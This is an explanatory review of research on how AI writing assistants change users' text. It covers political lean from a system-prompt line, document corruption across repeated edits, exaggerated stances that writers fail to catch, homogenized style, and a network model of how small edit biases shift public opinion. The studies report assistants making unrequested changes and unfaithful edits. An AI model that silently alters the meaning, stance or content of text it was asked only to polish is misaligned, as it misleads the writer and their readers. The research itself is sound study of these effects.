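X's instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers reran the test with each one removed in turn. Only one affected the imbalance: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about an unpopular opinion.) This line accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

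The line asks for objectivity and doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have known that it would favor one side of this issue. The case supports the view that influence should be chosen openly, since outsiders could find the cause only because X had published the text.

The audit covers only 78 posts from 2016 on a single topic, relies on a model for classification, and tests one version of Grok through xAI's API rather than the live button. Explaining a post is also a different task from editing one. But a writing assistant's system prompt could just as easily contain this kind of instruction. The audit also found the opposite lean on abortion from the editing test, so the direction isn't a fixed property of language models.

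### Errors that favor no side

Some unrequested changes have nothing to do with values. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts and recipes to code and sheet music.

Each test pairs an edit with its reverse. In one, a model splits an organization's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could score the result without a human-written answer. They ran ten pairs in a row, or 20 edits, on each document.

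The three best models were Gemini 3.1 Pro (with a final score of 80.9%), Claude 4.6 Opus (73.1%) and GPT-5.4 (71.5%). On average, they lost about a quarter of the content, while the average loss across all 19 models was half. Small errors accumulate, so a model that damages 1.4% of a document with each edit will have damaged about 25% after 20 edits (0.986 to the power of 20 is about 0.75). Giving four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code made their results slightly worse. Python code was the only kind of document that most of the models could handle with almost no loss.

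These losses are not a directional bias, because a missing ledger entry favors no side of an argument and the next document will lose something else. A directional bias is easier to detect across many documents. Suppose an assistant shifts the stance of letters by an average of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across letters. In a single letter, the random variation obscures the average shift. Averaged over 1,600 letters, the random variation shrinks to about 0.005 (0.20 divided by the square root of 1,600), while the average shift is still 0.05.

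The two problems need different checks. A careful person can catch a corrupted figure by comparing one document with its original, but finding a lean takes many such comparisons. DELEGATE-52 would not detect a lean, because its scores measure how much a document changed, not in which direction. A wrong salary in a job ad would barely change the output of the classifiers used by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

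Laban and colleagues also found that general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in their own purpose-built scores. An embedding model rates a recipe with 800 grams of butter as almost identical to the same recipe with 200. This is a second reason to be cautious about the distances in the essay study, which can be large when only the tone changes and tiny when "most" becomes "some".

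Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have succeeded the benchmark's three leading models, and the lower-scoring Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 also have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to how much today's best models corrupt documents. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and that progress has probably continued.

A more accurate model may still lean to one side, because it can make an edit without errors and still choose wording that favors that side. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma 3 12B, but its reversals on feminism, climate change, gun control and the death penalty still went mostly one way.

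## Do writers catch the changes when they review the text?

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured edits that nobody had reviewed. In ordinary use, writers read the edited text before sending it. If they notice unwanted changes and undo them, little of the shift in values will reach readers.

The largest test of whether writers catch the changes is an experiment on opinion paragraphs by Röttger and colleagues, first published in April 2026. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (2026) later added two studies of readers and slightly revised the estimates. For each of three propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory, writers had to edit the AI model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They then chose whether to use that paragraph or the one they had written themselves to explain their opinion to someone.

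Writers changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of those changes were minor. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version just to save work. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

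### How readers saw the same writers

About ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 questions about the text and its writer, without knowing that AI was involved. This produced 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs. The researchers compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI paragraph, including any edits the writer had made to it. They left out cases where the writer preferred their own text, because that writer would probably not have sent the AI version.

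All 29 impressions shifted by more than chance would explain. The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale when AI had helped.

| Impression of the text or writer | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Hopeful | +8.9 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Politically extreme | +4.3 |
| Excited | +4.1 |
| Fearful | −0.6 |
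| Open to changing their views | −0.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.1 |
| Angry | −3.2 |

Readers also judged the writer's background differently. With AI, the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high, which would raise a 50% probability to about 80%. The odds that they placed the writer in a higher bracket were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income. The odds that they saw the writer as White rose by only about a tenth.

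A writer whose first draft undersold them might welcome most of these changes, but AI help made readers' impressions of writers less accurate. Röttger and colleagues asked writers some of the same questions about themselves that readers had answered about them, and the two sets of answers were further apart when AI had helped. Many writers nevertheless felt that the AI paragraph expressed their opinion better.

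### What writers said they would accept

The researchers also asked writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they were "okay with" AI changing each impression. Agreement averaged 80.8 for seeming clearer and 72.5 for seeming more informative, but only 35.0 for seeming more politically extreme. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI altering how their opinions, emotions or background came across, but most of them approved paragraphs that did so.

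Perhaps the writers didn't know that AI could make these changes. To test this, the researchers recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up message, once before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. One message warned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views. Another mentioned only the welcome effects on clarity and relevance, and a third listed all four effects. None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred.

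Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, which leaves the possibility that writers accept some distortion in return for better prose. But a writer who has been warned that AI exaggerates opinions can still fail to notice which words in a particular paragraph overstate their view, especially when the average shift is about four points out of 100. The test could also easily have missed a rise of five percentage points in editing, because only 154 people saw the message about the unwelcome effects alone.

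### What the shifts did to readers

Two further studies, in June 2026, tested whether the changed impressions affected what readers did or believed. In the first, 802 people received 20p for each paragraph they read and decided how much of the money to give the writer. They were told that the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more indicated more trust. Readers gave 1.56p more when AI had helped with the paragraph.

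In the second, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than paragraphs written without AI.

Both effects were larger when the AI had changed readers' impressions more in the main study. The researchers selected the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest changes and the 200 with the smallest. Where the changes were large, AI help raised trust by 2.49p and persuasion by 2.87 points. Where they were small, it raised trust by 0.58p and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

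The researchers infer that distortion, rather than AI help as such, is responsible. But their measure of distortion averages the changes on all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness, so the pairs with the largest changes probably include many in which the writer's own paragraph was weak and the AI version was much better. Readers may have trusted and believed those versions because they were well written. Separating the effect of distortion from that of quality would require an experiment that varies how extreme a paragraph sounds while keeping its quality the same.

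The trust result also depends on readers not knowing about the AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) collected 990 evaluations from 261 people and found that telling readers about AI help generally made the writer seem less trustworthy and competent. But according to the University of Michigan's account of another study, readers who weren't told tended to assume that a person had written the message, even if they used AI heavily themselves.

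### Training a model to keep the writer's stance

If writers don't remove the exaggeration, the developer could try to prevent it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not work reliably, so Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models. These models predict how readers will perceive a writer's stance, rather than which answer people will prefer.

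The first model reads a finished paragraph and predicts where readers will place its writer on a scale from 0 to 100. The second reads only the writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed the writer from the writer's own paragraph. The assistant then generates ten candidate paragraphs, and the system selects the one whose predicted stance is about as far from the neutral midpoint of 50 as the second model's prediction. The system penalizes exaggeration about one and a half times as heavily as moderation (weights of 0.688 and 0.448) because more writers objected to exaggeration.

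Suppose the second model predicts that readers would place the writer at 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint of 50, and three of the candidates score 84, 76 and 66. The first is 14 points too extreme, so its penalty is 9.6 (14 × 0.688). The second is 6 points too extreme, for a penalty of 4.1, and the third is 4 points too moderate, for a penalty of 1.8 (4 × 0.448), so the system picks the third of these. The formula ignores which side of the midpoint a paragraph is on, so a candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match. The bullet points make such a reversal unlikely here, but this would be a serious fault if an assistant often reversed people's positions.

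With 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, this method cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. The starting figure is higher than in the main study because every paragraph came from bullet points. The method works on average but not for each text, because the two models' predictions on new examples were off by about 6 and 9 points, roughly as large as the exaggeration they are meant to correct.

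When a system filtered out extreme-sounding AI paragraphs, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without this filter. The selected paragraphs also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so filtering out extreme-sounding paragraphs also removes some of the clearest ones.

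Almost half is still a high rate of preference, and some writers may prefer the exaggerated version because it makes them sound better than they would alone. But a company that trains its assistant on what users pick would have little reason to adopt the method. The system selected only for stance, and one that also selected for clarity might keep more of what writers like. The researchers did not test such a system, nor did they test the method with people who ask an assistant to polish a finished paragraph.

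### From recalling ideas to judging suggestions

The writers in these experiments had an advantage most users lack, because they had already written a complete version of their own. Someone who writes with inline suggestions may never do so. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues studied this kind of writing by asking 19 people from the US and UK to write a post about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it. They interviewed the participants immediately afterward while replaying the text, cursor movements and suggestions on screen, so that participants could explain what they had been thinking at each moment. The researchers also analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions of the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

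In the standard psychological account of writing, a person searches their memory for ideas, puts them into words and then evaluates the result. Suggestions disrupted this order because they appeared after about two seconds without typing, when a writer is often thinking. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues call this attention capture.

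Writers usually decide whether to accept a suggestion by whether they agree with it. This test is easy to pass, because people agree with many statements they would never have thought of making. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants also took fluent prose as a sign of expertise. Two said that after a few good suggestions they began to accept new ones without reading them to the end.

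When writers edited suggestions they had accepted, they changed "however" to "but", cut words or added an experience of their own, though they usually kept the main idea and framing. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so it still determined what they wrote about.

The logs fit this description. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had a suggestion on the screen for roughly 110 seconds, compared with the 72 or so expected from the pauses of people writing alone. Much of the time they saved on typing therefore seems to have gone into reading suggestions.

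When participants saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their post covered it were about four times as high. The influence probably runs in both directions, because the assistant continues what the writer has begun. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. This is stronger evidence of the assistant's influence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

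Participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete or change a suggestion, but they had this control only over the ideas the assistant offered. By the time they reviewed a post, they could check whether they disagreed with anything in it, but not whether they would have written the same thing alone. Bhat and colleagues caution that the process may be weaker with tools that interrupt less often.

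### Editing to sound like yourself

Writers might catch more changes if they put more effort into reviewing the text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote texts for which they considered personal style important, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each person wrote two texts alone. For another four, they supplied the details and then spent at least two minutes editing an AI draft to sound like themselves.

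A model trained to recognize authors' styles scored the edited texts as closer to the person's own writing than the drafts were, and closer to that person's style than to other participants'. But the edited texts still resembled AI writing much more than they resembled what the same people had written alone. The participants didn't notice this gap, and rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as their unaided ones.

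Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may know a few famous signs of AI writing, such as the em dash, and miss the rest. Or the model may respond to features that people don't regard as part of their style. In that case, the participants were right and the measurement missed what matters to them. The comparison is also rough because participants wrote their unaided texts for different occasions from the edited ones. The result concerns style rather than opinions, but someone who can't tell that a text sounds unlike them may also miss a small change in how firmly it supports a position.

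### Does approval amount to endorsement?

A person who approves a text can be responsible for it even if they don't agree with every part. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), the philosopher Udo Schuklenk argues that people become accountable for a paper by submitting it, not by writing it. By the same reasoning, a manager who publishes an AI-polished job ad is accountable for a phrase they never noticed. *Authorship without writing* argues that, under certain conditions, even a person who has an LLM generate complete drafts can be in a similar position to a senior scientist who directs a project and vouches for it without writing a word.

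Writers may approve a text without agreeing with everything it says. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), an essay on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says it is risky to check whether an AI text reflects your own thoughts, because nodding along as you read is very different from producing the thoughts yourself.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how unreliable this kind of review can be. Fifty people picked the better answer from each of several pairs of AI answers, then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They reported only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

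The participants had little at stake, and the answers were about other people's questions. People are better at noticing changes to their own views, but in earlier studies cited by Wu, participants still noticed only a third to a half of the changes when researchers reversed their stated moral or political attitudes. This is also a reason for caution about the writers who said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own did, because they may have formed that judgment while reading it.

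Writers also approve the text as a whole. If they knowingly accept some exaggeration in exchange for clarity, as Röttger and colleagues suspect, they have consented to the exaggeration without agreeing with it. A reader who sees only the text can't know which parts the writer would have left out. But a writer who had no view before reading the draft may still approve it sincerely.

A writer's approval of an AI-revised text is better evidence that they endorse it if they had a position beforehand and compare the text with that position. One user of *PeerPen* (2026), a tool that suggests revisions to supportive messages in online mental health groups, said that seeing their original beside the proposed changes helped them choose rather than simply accept. This comparison is harder to make later, from memory. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (*The AI Memory Gap*, 2025) tested 184 people and found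 that users misremember whether they created something with AI.

A direct test would give writers the information that the pop-up messages lacked. After approving an AI paragraph, each writer would learn where readers of that version had placed them and where readers of their own version had placed them. Writers who still chose the AI paragraph would have accepted the specific change. If many switched back, that would show they had missed the change when they approved the paragraph.

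### What happens at work

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more when their job or reputation depends on the text. Workplace evidence on this is mixed. In the online marketplace studies, most employers and freelancers used AI drafts with little or no editing.

Health workers, by contrast, are much more selective. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 professionals at a New York health system and found that they used AI drafts of their replies to patients 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in real-world pilots and that nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them.

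Professionals can miss serious mistakes when they edit AI drafts. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

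Review removes many factual errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the notes. It adds that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A change in emphasis often involves an omission, such as when the draft leaves out a reservation the writer had. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details. Clinicians can check a draft against a patient's history, but a manager reviewing the tone of a job ad has no comparable record.

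These workplace studies count edits, errors or hires, but don't measure whether a reviewed document still expresses its writer's stance and priorities. To find out, an employer would need to have writers record their intentions before opening the assistant, then keep both the AI draft and the version they sent. Readers who didn't know which was which could then judge both against those intentions. References and policy papers would be good to start with, since their writers may later have to defend the wording.

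## Do small changes add up to uniform style and shifted opinion?

A slightly more conventional style does little harm to one polished letter, but when millions of people use the same few models, their texts could become more alike and the average opinion in them could shift. Texts can become more alike without the average changing. Suppose two people's views score 0.3 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and an assistant moves each a tenth of the way toward 0.6. The scores become 0.33 and 0.87, which are closer together but still average 0.6. If the assistant moves each a tenth of the way toward 0.7 instead, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but the average rises to 0.61.

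### Measuring variety in style

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of style or content across texts by different people. In an early co-writing experiment, Padmakumar and He (2023, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*) found that essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, were more alike than essays people wrote alone. Writing with GPT-3, which lacked that training, had no significant effect.

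*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study since then. It covers the 880,000 texts mentioned in the Nature Asia press release, drawn from seven datasets that include Reddit stories, local news, research abstracts, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026.

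Sourati and colleagues measured each text's complexity in five ways. One is the number of different words divided by the total, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Three others measure how many words occur only once, how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same, and how unpredictable the choice of words is. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically connected words in a sentence.

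Homogenization lowers the variance of these scores, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05. If polishing moves every score a fifth of the way toward the mean, the variance falls by 36%, to 0.032, although the scores are only 20% less spread out.

To test the effect of AI directly, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that variance fell by 21% to 50%, which means that the scores were roughly 11% to 29% less spread out. The main results cover requests to rephrase the text and requests to improve its syntax and grammar. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, request and type of text, and it fell most for stories that Llama 3 rephrased. When Llama 3 corrected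 the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%, though that could be due to chance.

The content changed much less. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs by eye and rated almost all of them "very similar". The similarity scores come from embeddings, so they may miss small changes in meaning.

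Sourati and colleagues also tracked public writing month by month from 2018. After ChatGPT's launch, variance began to fall or fell faster in Reddit stories, research abstracts and articles on Patch, a network of local news sites. This is weaker evidence of AI's effect. Variance in the abstracts was already falling. On Patch, it dropped sharply right at the launch, when few contributors could have been using ChatGPT, and the amount of AI text did not predict later changes in variance. On Reddit it did, but with a 20-month delay in a series of only 83 months, so the relationship could easily be a coincidence.

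Newer models have the same tendency. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. They used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and more punctuation. They also used a more varied vocabulary within each story, even though the stories as a group became more alike. Software that compared only style matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions to their originals, and did little better than chance with the other two models.

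### Toward whose style?

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tests whether an ordinary assistant favors one culture's way of writing. Naaman also helped run the Cornell co-writing experiments on opinion. The participants were 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, with no instruction to prefer any culture.

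The first food the AI assistant suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people kept typing instead of accepting these suggestions, but AI text still made up 53% of the average essay by Indian participants and 42% of the average essay by Americans.

Indian and American essays on the same subject had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on an embedding scale where identical texts score 1. The researchers also compared assisted writers from one country with unaided writers from the other. AI brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) more than it brought American writing closer to unaided Indian writing (0.12).

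The reported significance of these results is overstated because the main test treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent, when they come from only 118 people and every essay appears in dozens of pairs. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, a classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of essays written with AI. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people who used AI were Indian, always answering "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

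The emails contain no national dishes or festivals, so the drop there must come from other features of the writing. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain it either, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

It is less clear whether AI changed what people chose to write about. Three Indian participants who used AI named sushi as their favorite food, while none of those without AI did. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of Indian participants' essays written with AI and 54% of those written without it. The groups had only 36 and 24 people, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

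Sourati and colleagues also found a drift toward particular kinds of author. They trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. Accuracy fell by an average of six points, and the new errors more often classified the authors as older, male, Democratic, less empathetic and more concerned with morality. The results for age, sex and party come from speeches in Congress, and nobody tested whether human readers would draw the same conclusions.

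### Less distinctive grant proposals

In research funding, uniformity could affect which ideas receive public money. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied every US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) award made public from 2021 to 2025, as well as confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large universities.

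The researchers estimated the share of AI-modified sentences in each abstract from its word choice. They then measured each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked each year's grants by that distance. They compared grants held by the same scientist, which controls for the possibility that less adventurous scientists use more AI.

An increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness ranking of about 5 points out of 100 for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern.

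AI could produce this result just by making the wording more conventional. To check, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and this hardly changed how distinctive the abstracts were. This suggests that the projects themselves were closer to recently funded work.

The researchers call the result a correlation, and it doesn't establish that AI caused the pattern. A scientist might use AI mainly for a safe proposal written in a hurry and write the ambitious one alone. The rewriting check also doesn't show how AI might have had an effect. A scientist who asks a model which aims to include may get ideas that resemble funded projects, whereas one who asks it to rephrase finished aims probably won't.

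At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. At NSF, there was no significant difference. If AI use caused the difference at NIH, a scientist there has good reason to use it, even if the agency ends up with a narrower range of proposals.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, a writer who adopts the common style gains clearer, more familiar prose, but part of the harm from losing a distinctive voice falls on other people. Individuals may therefore conform more than is best for everyone. The researchers have not measured this loss in real writing, so the model offers a reason why too much conformity could occur but no estimate of how much there is.

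### Templates, editors and schools

Standardized prose is much older than AI. Companies have templates for references, newspapers have house styles, and schools teach the five-paragraph essay. Readers often benefit, because they know where to find what they need. Research abstracts were already becoming less varied before ChatGPT, which shows that a field can become more uniform without AI.

Some of the uniformity that AI adds comes from improving weak writing. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5 mini revise 1,375 student essays and GPT-5 score them. When the prompt was "Please improve the following essay", the variance in scores for how well the essays held together fell by 78%. The weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12.

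The 34 essays that had scored highest for originality of structure fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05, while the lowest-scoring ones rose. Some of this would happen anyway, because an essay with an unusually high score tends to score lower the next time. But an unusual structure can be deliberate, and an assistant that can't tell a deliberate choice from a mistake will change both.

AI's influence also extends further than that of a template or an editor. A newspaper's house style makes only its own articles alike, whereas the three companies' models in van Nuenen's study changed personal stories in the same ways, so switching between them would restore little variety. People filling in a template can also see it and decide to ignore it.

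Sourati and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because AI-influenced text will train later models. Mathematical work by Thejaswi and colleagues suggests that this isn't inevitable. Suppose one writer likes to use the first person in 20% of sentences and another in 80%, and their shared assistant uses it in 60%. If both settle halfway between their own preference and the assistant's rate, they end up at 40% and 70%, which halves the gap between them from 60 points to 30. If the company then keeps retraining the assistant on what they write, the assistant settles at 50% and the writers at 35% and 65%. Retraining has shifted the common style, but the gap is still 30 points.

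This depends on the writers keeping their original preferences. If people come to prefer the style they read most, the gap could keep shrinking.

### Whether prompts and personalization restore variety

Asking the assistant to preserve your voice only partly prevents the change in style. When van Nuenen added such an instruction, the average change was 32% smaller but went in the same direction. The instruction did more to stop the models from adding literary flourishes than from removing contractions and the word "I". Editing the draft by hand also restores only some of the variety in style. Baumler and colleagues had people edit drafts to sound like themselves, and the edited texts were still less varied in style than texts the participants wrote alone.

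More specific requests can increase variety in some respects. When Inoshita and colleagues asked the model to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve the logic, variance in depth of argument, as judged by GPT-5, rose by 89%, whereas it fell by 47% with a plain request to improve the essay. But the detailed prompt asked for counterarguments in every essay, including those by students who had chosen to argue one side, so the essays could vary more in depth while following a more uniform idea of what an essay should do.

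Another approach is to steer the model away from what it would usually write. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) introduces a way to do this that increased the variety of meaning in creative texts by 85% to 167% and removed 43% to 95% of the stock phrases. Of 16 people who tried it, 11 said they would use the strong version for several tasks, compared with 3 for the ordinary assistants. This shows that variety doesn't have to make the output less useful. But unusual text isn't necessarily closer to what the writer would have written, and in a reference or an apology that closeness matters more than novelty.

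Personalization adapts an assistant to each writer. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, this can preserve differences indefinitely if each assistant learns mostly from its own user, but the assistants become more alike again if they learn mostly from everybody's text. *FAVoR* (2026) addresses this problem in practice by training general writing ability across many authors. It keeps a separate component for each author's style and never averages it with the others. On blog and Reddit posts, this retained more of each author's style than standard methods did.

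There is little evidence yet from people using personalized assistants for their own work. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) reports that, among the third of campaigns with the highest quality ratings, personalized help made campaigns more creative than generic help did. This evidence is indirect, because creative campaigns can still resemble one another. A direct test would give one group a personalized assistant and another a generic one for several months, then compare how much the writing varies within each group and how closely each person's texts resemble their earlier writing.

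### When a lost style is also a lost value

A style change removes a value when it replaces wording that showed what the writer considers good, normal or important with wording that doesn't. Changing "gonna" to "going to" or making the link between two paragraphs clearer seldom does this.

The festival essays that Agarwal and colleagues collected contain a more serious case. An Indian participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who wrote with AI, mentioned lamps, fireworks and gifts and called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The first essay makes clear that the festival is religious for its writer, while the second could almost describe Christmas. Because different people wrote the essays, the second writer may never have intended to mention worship, but several AI suggestions like these would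 make worship easy to leave out.

Changes in grammar can remove a value from a personal story. Van Nuenen found that the revised versions had fewer words such as "because", more abstract language, and a narrator who looked back on events from a distance. Someone who writes "I lied because I was scared" accepts responsibility for the lie. "Fear can lead to dishonesty" might score as similar in meaning, but it no longer identifies anyone who lied. This loss would matter a great deal in an apology letter or application essay.

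Statistical cues to a person's values are a less convincing example. Sourati and colleagues found that people who care more about loyalty use slightly more words about friends, and that this connection was no longer statistically significant after models rewrote their texts. But the correlation had only fallen from 0.075 to 0.060, and even the original was too weak to reveal much about any one writer. A much stronger connection, between religious words and a concern with purity, the value people expressed most plainly in these texts, persisted after rewriting (0.206 before and 0.211 after).

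### How a small lean spreads through a network

Style becomes uniform when many people's texts move toward the same norm. For opinions to shift as well, readers have to respond to what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues found in an editing test that AI models push posts toward one side of many issues. They also built a mathematical model of how this could affect readers' opinions, extending one that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

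People in the network post and read in rounds. After each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of the opinion they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts, which an AI has edited:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

In the simplest version, the AI keeps most of each opinion and pulls the rest toward a fixed point:

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
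|---|---|---|
| i, j | A person in the network (i) and someone whose posts that person reads (j) | Anyone |
| t | The number of rounds so far | Starts at 0 |
| xᵢ(t) | Person i's opinion after t rounds, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) | Starts at 0.5 |
| λᵢ | Stubbornness, the weight that person i gives to their initial opinion | 0.2 |
| Wᵢⱼ | Person j's share of the total influence that others have on person i | Any shares that add up to 1 |
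| Σⱼ | The sum over everyone whose posts person i reads | |
| f | The change the AI makes to an opinion between writer and reader | |
| m | The share of an opinion that the AI keeps | 0.9 |
| ν | The opinion that the AI pulls toward | 0.7 |

In the example, everyone starts at 0.5, so without AI nobody's opinion would ever change. With AI, a person at 0.5 publishes a post that reads as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02 from a single edit.

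Everyone now reads posts at 0.52. Each person gives a weight of 0.2 to their initial opinion and 0.8 to what they read, so the new opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. In the next round, people write posts at 0.516, the AI shifts them to 0.534, and opinions rise to 0.528. After a third round, opinions reach 0.536.

The steps get smaller because people's initial opinions hold them back and because the AI has less distance left to pull. Opinions stop moving at the value x for which another round changes nothing:

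x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

This gives 0.28x = 0.156, so x is about 0.557. The network has moved by 0.057, almost three times as much as one edit moved one post.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks in which everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence. The final shift in average opinion is the average bias of a single edit multiplied by

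(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here that is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.86. The result depends heavily on stubbornness, the weight people give their initial opinions. At a weight of 0.5, the network would settle at 0.518, a slightly smaller shift than one edit produces. At 0.05, it would settle at about 0.63. It could never pass 0.7 in this example, because that is the point the AI pulls opinions toward.

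The shift in opinion also depends on how many people use the AI. If a random 60% of the people in everyone's feed used it, opinion in the example would settle at about 0.54. The 40% who don't use it would move just as far, because they read the edited posts too.

### Simulations on real networks

People start with different opinions, and a real AI shifts some posts by a larger proportion than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated the process on part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They replaced the straight-line formula for f with curves fitted to the edits Gemma 3 12B made in their editing test. In the simulation, some users had the AI edit every post and the rest never used it. Simulations on parts of the Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

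In one simulation, 40% of users initially leaned in favor of abortion, and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. As the share of AI users increased, it moved in favor, the direction Gemma had edited posts on the subject. Across topics, a stronger bias in the edits generally went with a larger opinion shift in the network.

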